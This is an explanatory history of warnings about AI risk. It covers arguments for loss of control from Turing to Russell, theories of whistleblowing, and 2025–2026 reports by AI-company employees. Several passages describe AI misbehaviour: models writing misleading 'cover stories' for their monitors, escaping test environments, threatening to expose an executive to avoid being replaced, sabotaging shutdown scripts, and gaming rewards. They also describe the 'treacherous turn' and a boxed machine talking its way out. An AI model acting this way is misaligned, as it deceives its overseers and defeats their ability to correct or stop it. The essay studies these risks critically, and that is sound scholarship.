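# Warnings about AI risk and the employees who raise them: a history

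## Who warns about AI, and what employees know that others do not

A warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that AI systems do or could do serious harm and that someone should act. Mathematicians and computer scientists have issued such warnings since the early 1950s, when no machine could hold a conversation. Journalists, civil-rights lawyers and academic researchers later added complaints about particular products. In the 2020s, employees of the companies that build the most capable systems also became prominent in raising warnings. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the United States government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow AI development.

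The warnings concern several kinds of harm. Present harms come from systems already in use, and include discrimination, surveillance and dangerous advice. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Existential risk, the most severe category, is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. They add that experts disagree about how likely this is.

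### How a model reaches the public

Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict text. Given the start of a document, an LLM produces a likely continuation. A model that does this well enough can converse, write code and use software tools. The company OpenAI brought such a system to a mass audience when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

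LLMs are a type of foundation model, which takes large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can then be used for many different applications. Bommasani and colleagues reserve the word "frontier" for the most capable foundation models. Their examples from March 2025 came from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Newer models have since replaced all of those models, but the companies are largely the same. Most of the employees who speak up in public work, or used to work, at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (whose main AI laboratory is Google DeepMind) or Meta.

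Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Post-training refines the model for particular tasks, and much of the recent gain in ability comes from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. One of the main post-training methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model works by trial and error and receives rewards for passing tests. A known weakness of this method is that more capable models also get better at gaming their rewards, and may bypass a safety guardrail if cheating scores higher, as Madison Mills of the news site Axios explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Preventing this is part of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

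Next, staff test what the model can do and how it behaves, sometimes with outside evaluators. Deployment often begins inside the company, where employees may use a model for some time before it is released to the public, if it is released at all. After release, the company watches for misuse and failures. Developers increasingly spread their safeguards over training, deployment and later monitoring, so that a single failure does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth.

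The period of internal use matters a great deal for the history of warnings because a rule that applies only at public release does not cover a powerful model running inside its developer's systems. Anthropic accepts the point, and one of its spokespeople told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### What a warning rests on

Some warnings are arguments about machines that nobody has built yet. In a comment beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao, a technical employee of OpenAI, argued that once AI can make better AI, progress may feed on itself like a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and that no single developer is willing to stop alone. Gao works at a frontier company, but his argument does not depend on that. Anyone can examine its premises, such as whether AI research speeds up when AI does it, or whether a bottleneck like computing power would hold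 it back. The weakness of such arguments is that they can remain unresolved for decades, because the event that would settle them has not happened.

Other warnings rest on measurement of a system in use. In 2016 reporters at the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook sorted its users by "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude some of those groups from seeing their advertisements. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal recounts in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Facebook first defended the categories as a way to show people more relevant advertisements, then three months later removed them for housing, credit and employment. Others could check this evidence, but outsiders could examine only what reached them. When the American Civil Liberties Union later accused Facebook of letting employers aim job advertisements only at men, its lawyer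 found it hard to identify the people affected, because users cannot know which advertisements they were never shown.

An insider's warning rests on unpublished knowledge. In November 2026 Mills reported, from more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said these models had been hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the humans who monitored them. If true, this is more alarming than anything the public could learn by using a released chatbot, but it is also much harder to check, because the sources were anonymous and outsiders cannot access the models to repeat the tests. Some of the insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted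 the companies to stop training new models altogether.

Warnings often mix testimony with argument. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which is a report of what insiders think. It also argues that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The employer's name next to a signature is most of the reason to believe the testimony, but it adds little to the argument, which should be judged on its premises.

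### What employees can see, and what they stand to lose

Bommasani and colleagues observe that most of what the public learns about developers' practices comes from the developers' own deliberate disclosures. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for information about the measures that reduce them, and 15% for downstream impact, which is roughly who uses the models and with what effect. These figures are two years old, and they grade disclosure, so a low score shows that outside researchers had little to work with, not that a company behaved badly.

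Outside researchers can fill only part of this gap by testing models. They can usually test only released models, and they need the company's permission. Bommasani and colleagues report that terms of service often forbid the relevant research, so people who look for safety flaws risk a ban or even legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor" to protect such work. When a company invites evaluators to test a model before release, the public may not learn how long they had with it, who paid them, or what they had to keep confidential.

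Employees may use a model months before anyone outside the company does, and it can be much more capable than the models available to the public. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, with an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude. Employees can also read test results that never appear in a published report, and they hear about incidents early. *Pacing the Frontier* followed OpenAI's disclosure that two models under test had escaped a laboratory environment, as reported in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In a case like that, the insiders' main advantage is that they learn of the incident before the public does. Company decisions are even harder to observe from outside. According to Mills, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to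 keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

Inside knowledge does not make an employee a better judge of every question, though people easily mistake it for authority on the whole subject. Someone who runs cybersecurity tests may have no special insight into how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager, or into what another team at the company found last week. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that developers alone can fully understand the risks of what they build, and they note that outside evaluators are more numerous, more varied and independent.

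Employees also have more to lose. Much of their pay may come as shares or share rights that they earn by staying for a set time. Their colleagues are often their friends and their most likely future employers. Confidentiality agreements cover the facts that would make a warning persuasive. Christopher Wylie faced this problem in 2018, when he described how his former employer, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target voters. Federal inquiries followed his disclosure. Katyal counts Wylie among the first and few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

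These stakes affect how strong a warning is as evidence. When people speak against their employer's interest and stand to lose by it, others have some reason to think the concern is sincere, though a sincere concern can still be wrong. The inference weakens when the employer approves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording of the July 2026 petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers may still have been sincere, but OpenAI employees probably risked little by signing.

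### Leaving, objecting and reporting

The standard terms for the choices open to an organisation's members come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm or other organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong, but not what. Complaints give managers more information, but they take effort and may fail. When leaving is easy, an organisation can lose the members most likely to object, though loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to try to change it.

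Whistleblowing is a form of voice, and most later research uses the definition that the management scholars Near and Miceli gave in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). They defined a whistleblower as a present or former member of an organisation who discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to a person or body that may be able to do something about them. Someone who has resigned can therefore still be a whistleblower. Near and Miceli also included people who report to someone inside the organisation, whereas some scholars counted only disclosures to outsiders. They reasoned that even an internal report may threaten managers, because it shows that somebody knows about the practice and means to stop it.

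Near and Miceli's account is hard to apply to AI cases for two reasons. First, they describe whistleblowers as lacking the authority to change what the organisation does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but a chief executive who asks for regulation of the whole industry is not a whistleblower in this sense. The second difficulty is the word "illegitimate". An employee who suggests improvements to a legitimate activity is not blowing the whistle, yet Near and Miceli concede that legitimacy depends on who is judging. Bommasani and colleagues note that a company may break no law when it releases a model without following its own published safety policy. And if an engineer thinks it immoral to train the next model, while the managers regard training it as the company's ordinary business, the definition gives no way to decide which of them is right.

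Near and Miceli also write that observers must judge a practice to be wrong before they report it, which is easier when the evidence is unambiguous. They must think it serious, know where to report it, expect a report to work and see no other way to stop it. Their decision depends too on the personal harm they might suffer and whether another job is available. Near and Miceli drew on a 1981 survey of United States federal employees in which about 80% of respondents put effectiveness among their two most important motives, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation. Those employees were in a very different position from AI researchers with valuable shares, but the result suggests that fear is only part of why people keep quiet and that many doubt anyone will act.

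Employees who resign quietly tell outsiders the least. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in May 2024 with a message that praised the company and contained no complaint. Six months earlier he had taken part in the board's brief removal of Altman, and outsiders could only guess at the connection between the two events. People who leave quietly can still speak out later. Willison (2026) lists Sutskever among the signers of the July 2026 statement, under the name of his new company, Safe Superintelligence.

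Employees who object internally stay in their jobs and keep the company's information confidential. The debates that Mills describes at Anthropic and OpenAI began this way, with employees questioning releases and training runs among people who already knew the facts and could change the plan. Some staff are employed to raise such concerns, such as the OpenAI employees who work on preparedness for misaligned models. Near and Miceli noticed the same arrangement among auditors, whose duties may require them to report wrongdoing even as they face unofficial pressure to stay silent. While an objection stays internal, the public cannot know that anyone made it or how managers replied. Employees who describe the dispute to a reporter are using a different form of voice, which carries different risks.

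Employees who sign a public letter reveal their names but need not disclose anything confidential. The July 2026 signers asked for "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of frontier AI development, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. Having many signers gives a letter its force and protects each of them, since a company can hardly punish hundreds of its staff along with its own chief scientist. But a letter that so many people will sign has to be vague. Fortune (2026) described this one as a request for the means to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", which leaves room both for signers who want a slowdown now and for those who hope never to need one.

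A report to a regulator can be narrow and specific, because it goes to a body with power over the matter. For example, Susan Ray, who worked in a Canadian hospital, told her superiors that a nurse was dealing inappropriately with psychologically disturbed patients, without result. She then complained to the College of Nursing Ontario, the profession's regulator. According to *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, an article in the journal *Current Sociology*, she drew criticism from her colleagues as well as from the nurse she had accused.

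## The argument that machines could escape human control, 1951 to 2022

The oldest warning about AI, in its developed form, is that a very capable machine may pursue a goal its makers did not intend, and that they may then be unable to correct or stop it. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers contributed parts of this argument between 1951 and the 2010s, when they had no machine to test it on. For most of that time, their colleagues ignored it or thought it fanciful.

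### Turing and Wiener on control and purpose

The fear that machines will displace people is older than the computer. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and urged people to destroy them all, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI.

The mathematician Alan Turing applied the idea to computers in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk on the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. He thought it probable that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers." He argued that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. In another radio talk that year, he mentioned turning off the machines' power at strategic moments. But he did not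 explain why a machine built to serve people would act against their wishes.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had refused in 1947 to share his military research, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can act in ways their programmers do not foresee. He was disputing the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, which would mean they can always step in and change what it does. His example was a checkers program that used the record of its past games to adjust how much weight it gave to each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that person had not anticipated.

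A machine like that pursues whatever goal its makers have given it, and they may have stated that goal badly. Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody can train it on real wars, so it must learn from a war game, and if the game's scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt should first make certain that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it."

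Wiener also explained why operators might not interrupt a machine in time. A patient with locomotor ataxia can have healthy muscles and still fall over, because he gets no signal about the position of his legs. Similarly, the operators of a fast machine may have a working off switch but not learn that they should use it until the damage is done. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than they are, as long as it acts faster than they can understand what it is doing.

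### Good and Vinge on runaway progress

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

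Later writers often quote this passage without its final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that they also omit the paper's opening, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1965, then, Good was recommending the machine as a remedy for dangers such as nuclear war, with a caution attached. Barrat found that Good had reversed himself in a 1998 biographical note, which suggested replacing "survival" with "extinction". Good now thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

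Good had already considered the off switch in a 1970 article that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. He imagined a machine that advised on the appointment of its own operators. It could recommend high pay, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Each recommendation would look sensible at the time. Good concluded that people should pay attention to what the machine is trying to achieve, as they do with politicians.

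The main explanation of why people would build such a thing at all comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that work on superhuman machines would continue even if every government feared them, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first." A writer named Cade had already described a similar race between nations in 1966, but Vinge made the argument general and used it against the two obvious precautions.

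One precaution is to confine the machine and examine its advice before acting on it. To show how this could fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly than they do. An hour for the guards would be more than a century for the prisoner, who would have ample time to devise advice that seemed helpful but led to release. The other precaution is to build rules into the machine. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable than machines without them, so competitors would prefer the dangerous ones.

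### Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell on goals

Wiener's examples involve a badly chosen purpose, such as making as many bottles as possible. It is less obvious that a harmless purpose could be dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that it could in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008. He wrote that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals from change. He called these tendencies drives, and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted."

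A rational system, in the economists' sense, gives every possible outcome a score, weights the scores by their probability and picks the action with the best expected result. Omohundro (2013) later used this definition to explain the reasoning in *Rational agents have universal drives*, with the example of a robot whose score depends only on winning chess games against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so preventing that scores higher than allowing it. If the person is likely to keep trying, killing them scores higher still, and nothing in the robot's scoring counts against murder. Stealing money is worthwhile because money buys chess tutors. The robot would also resist being reprogrammed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. All of these actions follow from how the robot scores outcomes, and none requires it to feel anger or fear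 or to wish to live.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned these observations into two general theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which a system could use just to count grains of sand. The thesis implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is right and do it. Bostrom added that the thesis holds even if there are objective moral facts, because a system might plan very well without being motivated by them. The thesis is a claim about what is possible and does not establish which goals developers will produce.

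Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, restates Omohundro's drives more cautiously. Some intermediate aims, such as continuing to exist, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return to stay out of trouble, but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience and added a reason why testing might fail. An extract published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes developers who observe for years that smarter systems cause fewer accidents. They test a new system in isolation, and it behaves well. But a system with the wrong goal would also have reason to behave well while it was weak, because its developers would change it if it behaved badly.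 Once it was strong enough to resist them, it would stop cooperating, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued that his own field had defined success wrongly. For decades, researchers had built machines to achieve objectives that people specify. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls this the standard model and considers it unworkable, because outside games and laboratories people can seldom state their objectives completely. In a 2014 comment on the website Edge, he wrote that a system optimising a quantity that depends on only some features of the world will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about but left out of the objective. His example from current technology was the software that selects social media posts to get clicks, which he argues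 will learn to make users more predictable.

Russell also proposed a remedy, a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. He and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it is considering an action that it estimates has a 60% chance of being worth 50 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 10, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine instead proposes the action and lets the user decide, a user who knows what he wants will permit it only in the good case. The expected value is then 30, so the machine does best by letting the user switch it off. This advantage vanishes when the machine is certain what the user wants, and shrinks when the user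 is likely to decide badly. Russell lists further unsolved problems, including what a machine should do when people want different things.

### The assembled argument

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. People will eventually build machines that outperform them at most intellectual work, including the design of machines.
2. Such ability does not by itself give a machine goals that people would approve of.
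3. Developers cannot reliably state what they want, or make sure that a machine's goals match it.
4. Most goals give a capable machine reasons to gain resources and to prevent people from stopping or altering it.
5. The machine could act on those reasons before people noticed the fault and corrected it.
6. Competition will lead somebody to build and use such machines before anyone knows how to make them safe.

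The conclusion is that people may permanently lose control. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) maps the book's reasoning and gives its central thesis as the claim that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, meaning one to expect without a deliberate effort to prevent it. This is weaker than a prediction that catastrophe will happen, and readers on both sides have often missed the difference.

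An argument with many steps can also look stronger than it is, because the doubts about each step add up. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones held. Every estimate was at least 40%, but multiplied together they gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He raised his overall estimate to more than 10% the following year. Critics of this method reply that a catastrophe could happen in several ways, and that a list of required steps counts only one of them. The numbers are personal judgements, but they show exactly where two people disagree. Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth and fifth premises.

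#### Do capable systems seek power?

Chess programs have beaten human champions since the late 1990s, but none has resisted being switched off, because they evaluate moves on a board and have no representation of the off switch. Omohundro's reasoning applies to a system, however skilled, only if it can take account of its own situation, including the people who can stop it, and has a goal that extends beyond the moment of shutdown. Bostrom includes the condition about goals when he discusses self-preservation. He also describes cases in which an agent would willingly change its goals, for instance to convince a trading partner that it will keep its word.

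The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador raised a different objection in a 2019 *Scientific American* article. They argued that humans and other animals want to survive and dominate because evolution selected for those instincts, and that engineers have no reason to build them into machines. This is a good answer to films about vengeful robots, but it does not address Omohundro's argument, in which the chess robot protects itself only because it cannot win games while unplugged.

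A better objection is that developers don't write a list of scores into a large language model. They train it to predict text and then adjust it with rewards, so it may lack the stable goal that the argument assumes. Its behaviour may depend more on the habits of the people in its training data than on any calculation of expected results. But companies now train these models to complete long tasks with little supervision, which requires them to plan around obstacles. Experiments are needed to find out how closely a given model resembles Omohundro's rational agent.

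#### Is self-improvement fast?

Good's reasoning shows that better machines would help to make better machines, but not how quickly, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. In a simple model, a machine's ability *I* grows at a rate proportional to *I* raised to some power *k*. If *k* is less than 1, returns diminish and the percentage growth rate falls. If *k* equals 1, ability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If *k* is greater than 1, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time; in practice, growth continues until something else limits it. Good's argument establishes that *I* belongs in the equation but does not determine *k*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent recent advocates of the control argument, wrote a paper of about ninety pages on the returns from using better machines to improve machines and called the subject an open problem.

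Progress also depends on more than intelligence, since new chips take time to manufacture and experiments take time to run. Vinge accepted that the runaway might never start. In that case, he wrote, hardware would stop improving because people could not automate its increasingly complex design. At a 1992 workshop he cited, some participants estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others suspected the gap was as large as a factor of ten billion. Researchers in 2026 have better evidence because AI now does part of the work of AI research. The feedback therefore exists, but how strong it will become is still disputed.

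The control argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Wiener's version requires only that machines work faster than their supervisors, and Russell's only that they be good at achieving badly stated objectives. Slow improvement would lower the risk but not remove it, because people would have more time to find and fix faults.

#### Could people correct faults in time?

Engineers normally release imperfect products, learn from failures and repair them, which is how aviation became safe. Anyone who thinks AI will be different has to explain why engineers could not do the same after the first serious failure. Writers have given several reasons: the machine acts too quickly, it influences the people who could switch it off, or it hides the fault until repair is impossible.

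Concealment is the most troubling premise because it undermines the evidence. If a safe system and a deceptive one would both pass a test, examiners can't use the result to tell which they have. Sceptics find this suspicious, since it allows a believer to treat good behaviour as a sign of danger. But Bostrom's scenario has a weak point, because it requires a system to become good at deception without first being bad at it while developers were watching. If weaker systems attempt deception clumsily, their developers will catch some of them and learn what to look for. Researchers can also try to read a model's internal workings, which would give them evidence besides its behaviour. So this premise depends partly on how closely developers look, and on whether they delay a release when they find something.

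### How the field received the warnings

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener's argument in *Science* within months, in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will of its own, and, apart from malfunctions, puts out nothing that people have not put in. Wiener had attacked this belief, and Samuel defended it even though his own program had learned to beat him at checkers. Samuel was right that his program had no intentions, but Wiener's argument did not depend on intentions, because a machine that follows its instructions exactly can still ruin the person who worded them badly.

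Good's paper attracted less notice. In it he wrote that his ideas might seem fanciful but deserved "emphasis outside of science fiction", yet they remained largely within it. In 1970 he called for an association to study the subject and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists only four new contributions from 1971 to 1992, including a novel and another work by Good. The timeline records original ideas and not every discussion, but four is still very few for a danger on this scale.

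Professional researchers first examined the argument formally in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading figures, who met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. In their interim report, the panel members expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. But they recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, work that might help prevent such outcomes.

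The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, based an open letter on that same combination in January 2015. The letter said AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and called for research to make them robust and beneficial. An accompanying paper set out research priorities, from verifying software to keeping control of advanced systems. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Russell and the founders of DeepMind signed the letter, as did many researchers who did not particularly fear extinction. It was easy to sign because it did not call for anyone to stop anything. Musk gave $10 million for research grants the same month. The letter made the subject respectable, which Good had failed to do in forty years, by leaving out the claim that most people disputed.

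Many prominent researchers remained unconvinced. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Others complained that talk of superintelligence distracted from bias and job losses. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, two-thirds said it was more than 25 years away and a quarter said it would never come. He took this as evidence that experts did not consider it a threat, but he had asked them about dates, and people can consider something both distant and dangerous. Ng's comparison has the same weakness, because whether to worry about Mars depends on how soon people will go and how long it takes to prepare.

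### The false-alarm objection

A more serious objection than the joke about Mars is that AI researchers have predicted the imminent arrival of human-level machines before and been wrong. Good's own forecasts are an example. Muehlhauser (2016) traced them through Good's publications in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the century, and in 1970 he expected it in about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

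Many others shared his confidence. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. According to Muehlhauser, this confidence peaked between 1956 and 1973. A second boom followed in the early 1980s, but its enthusiasts mostly hoped to sell narrow programs that imitated an expert's decisions, and they seldom promised general intelligence.

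Early AI researchers made more cautious forecasts than people often claim. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained glaring errors, such as calling Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, about 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Muehlhauser found that most researchers had learned to avoid bold forecasts by the mid-1970s.

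The usual reply to the objection is that predicting when a machine of this kind will exist is separate from claiming that people may be unable to control it if it does. The failure of the prediction in 1978 or 1994 does not weaken the claim about danger. Turing's broadcast and Wiener's article gave no date for a takeover. When friends of Wiener predicted master-level chess machines within 10 to 25 years, he declined to endorse the figure. Most of the failed forecasts were promises by enthusiasts, so they discredit optimism about AI at least as much as fear of it.

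This reply is logically sound but does not fully answer the objection. People who misjudged how hard intelligence is to build may also have misjudged how it would behave. A warning without a date cannot be proved wrong, so listeners can reasonably give it less weight. Timing also matters for practical decisions, since safeguards that researchers designed in 1970 for the computers of the time would probably have been useless for language models. Good himself answered that a small chance of an enormous effect, beneficial or harmful, justifies early discussion. That argument supports forming an association and doing some research, but it would not have justified halting computer science.

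Bostrom expected the objection that earlier alarms had been mistaken. In his scenario, nobody listens to the last alarm partly because the earlier ones were wrong. Sceptics have also made confident errors. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story in 2014 to show that experts who call something impossible can quickly be proved wrong. It is only one anecdote, though, and many inventions that sounded impossible have never been built.

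Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, so he gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. By 2026 that period had not ended, and AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Past overconfidence about capability is now a poor reason to dismiss the first premise, and it was never much of a reason to dismiss the others.

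### From argument to experiment

The debate changed once researchers found versions of the problem small enough to study. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, did this by discussing accidents involving an ordinary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter. If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might shut off its vision. Its owner cannot inspect every floor it cleans, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting, and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. Each example illustrates a general problem that a student could work on with existing software.

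Later in 2016 OpenAI described a laboratory example of the problem with machines' purposes that Wiener had warned about in 1960. It had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. The fault put nobody in danger, and a skilled programmer could have fixed the reward in an afternoon, but nobody had designed the program to behave this way.

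Language models made it possible to test the premise about power-seeking. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could read and send email. When a model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it sometimes threatened to expose him. Models from every developer showed harmful behaviour of this general kind in at least some runs. Anthropic had written the scenarios to leave the models few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. They show, however, that current models can carry out the sequence of steps that Omohundro predicted.

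It is harder to establish why a model misbehaves than to show that it does. In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit group, found that some OpenAI models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down mid-task. Staff at Google DeepMind then ran a similar test on one of their own models, and the resistance disappeared when the instructions stated clearly that shutdown took priority. In that model, at least, confusion about which instruction to follow explained the result better than a goal of survival. Tests of deception are also hard to interpret. Later that year, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained two models to behave less deceptively, and covert misbehaviour in their tests fell about thirtyfold. But the models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested, which may account for some of the improvement.

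By 2026, incidents no longer came only from scenarios that researchers had written to provoke them. Two OpenAI models, for example, escaped from a test environment. These failures are evidence that capable systems may evade control. They are weaker evidence that nobody will correct such faults in time, because people at the companies discovered them soon enough to report them.

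## Warnings about systems already in use

Other critics focused on what existing machines were already doing to people. One of their earliest worries was that people would trust computers too much. In 1964 the journalist Gilbert Burck wrote in *Fortune* that capable computers would "beguile" people into giving up important decisions, including moral ones, according to Kahn's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024).

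### From ELIZA to a theory of bias

Two years later Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and rearranged the sentence by a fixed rule, so that "I am unhappy" might produce "How long have you been unhappy?" When it found no keyword, it gave a stock reply such as "Please go on."

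Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists proposed that similar programs could treat hundreds of patients. These reactions disturbed him, and in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." He also argued that people should not give computers work such as judging a defendant or treating a patient, even if computers can do it, because it requires understanding that comes from living a human life.

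John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book moralistic and incoherent. Weizenbaum's evidence was thin. He had a few striking anecdotes but no data on how many users were misled or whether any of them came to harm. If computer therapy works, banning it would also hurt patients who can get no other kind.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of discussions at a Xerox laboratory in California in 1981, feared that governments would rely on software in a nuclear crisis. American warning computers had falsely shown Soviet attacks in November 1979, because of a training exercise, and in June 1980, because of a faulty chip. The group campaigned against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from one of the project's advisory panels, made the main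 technical argument, that nobody could test the software realistically before the one battle in which it had to work. Supporters replied that a loosely coordinated design could tolerate errors in its parts. The United States never built the shield, so neither side was proved right. Most of these critics spoke as members of a profession, unlike the Google staff who protested in 2018 against their own employer's military contract, Project Maven.

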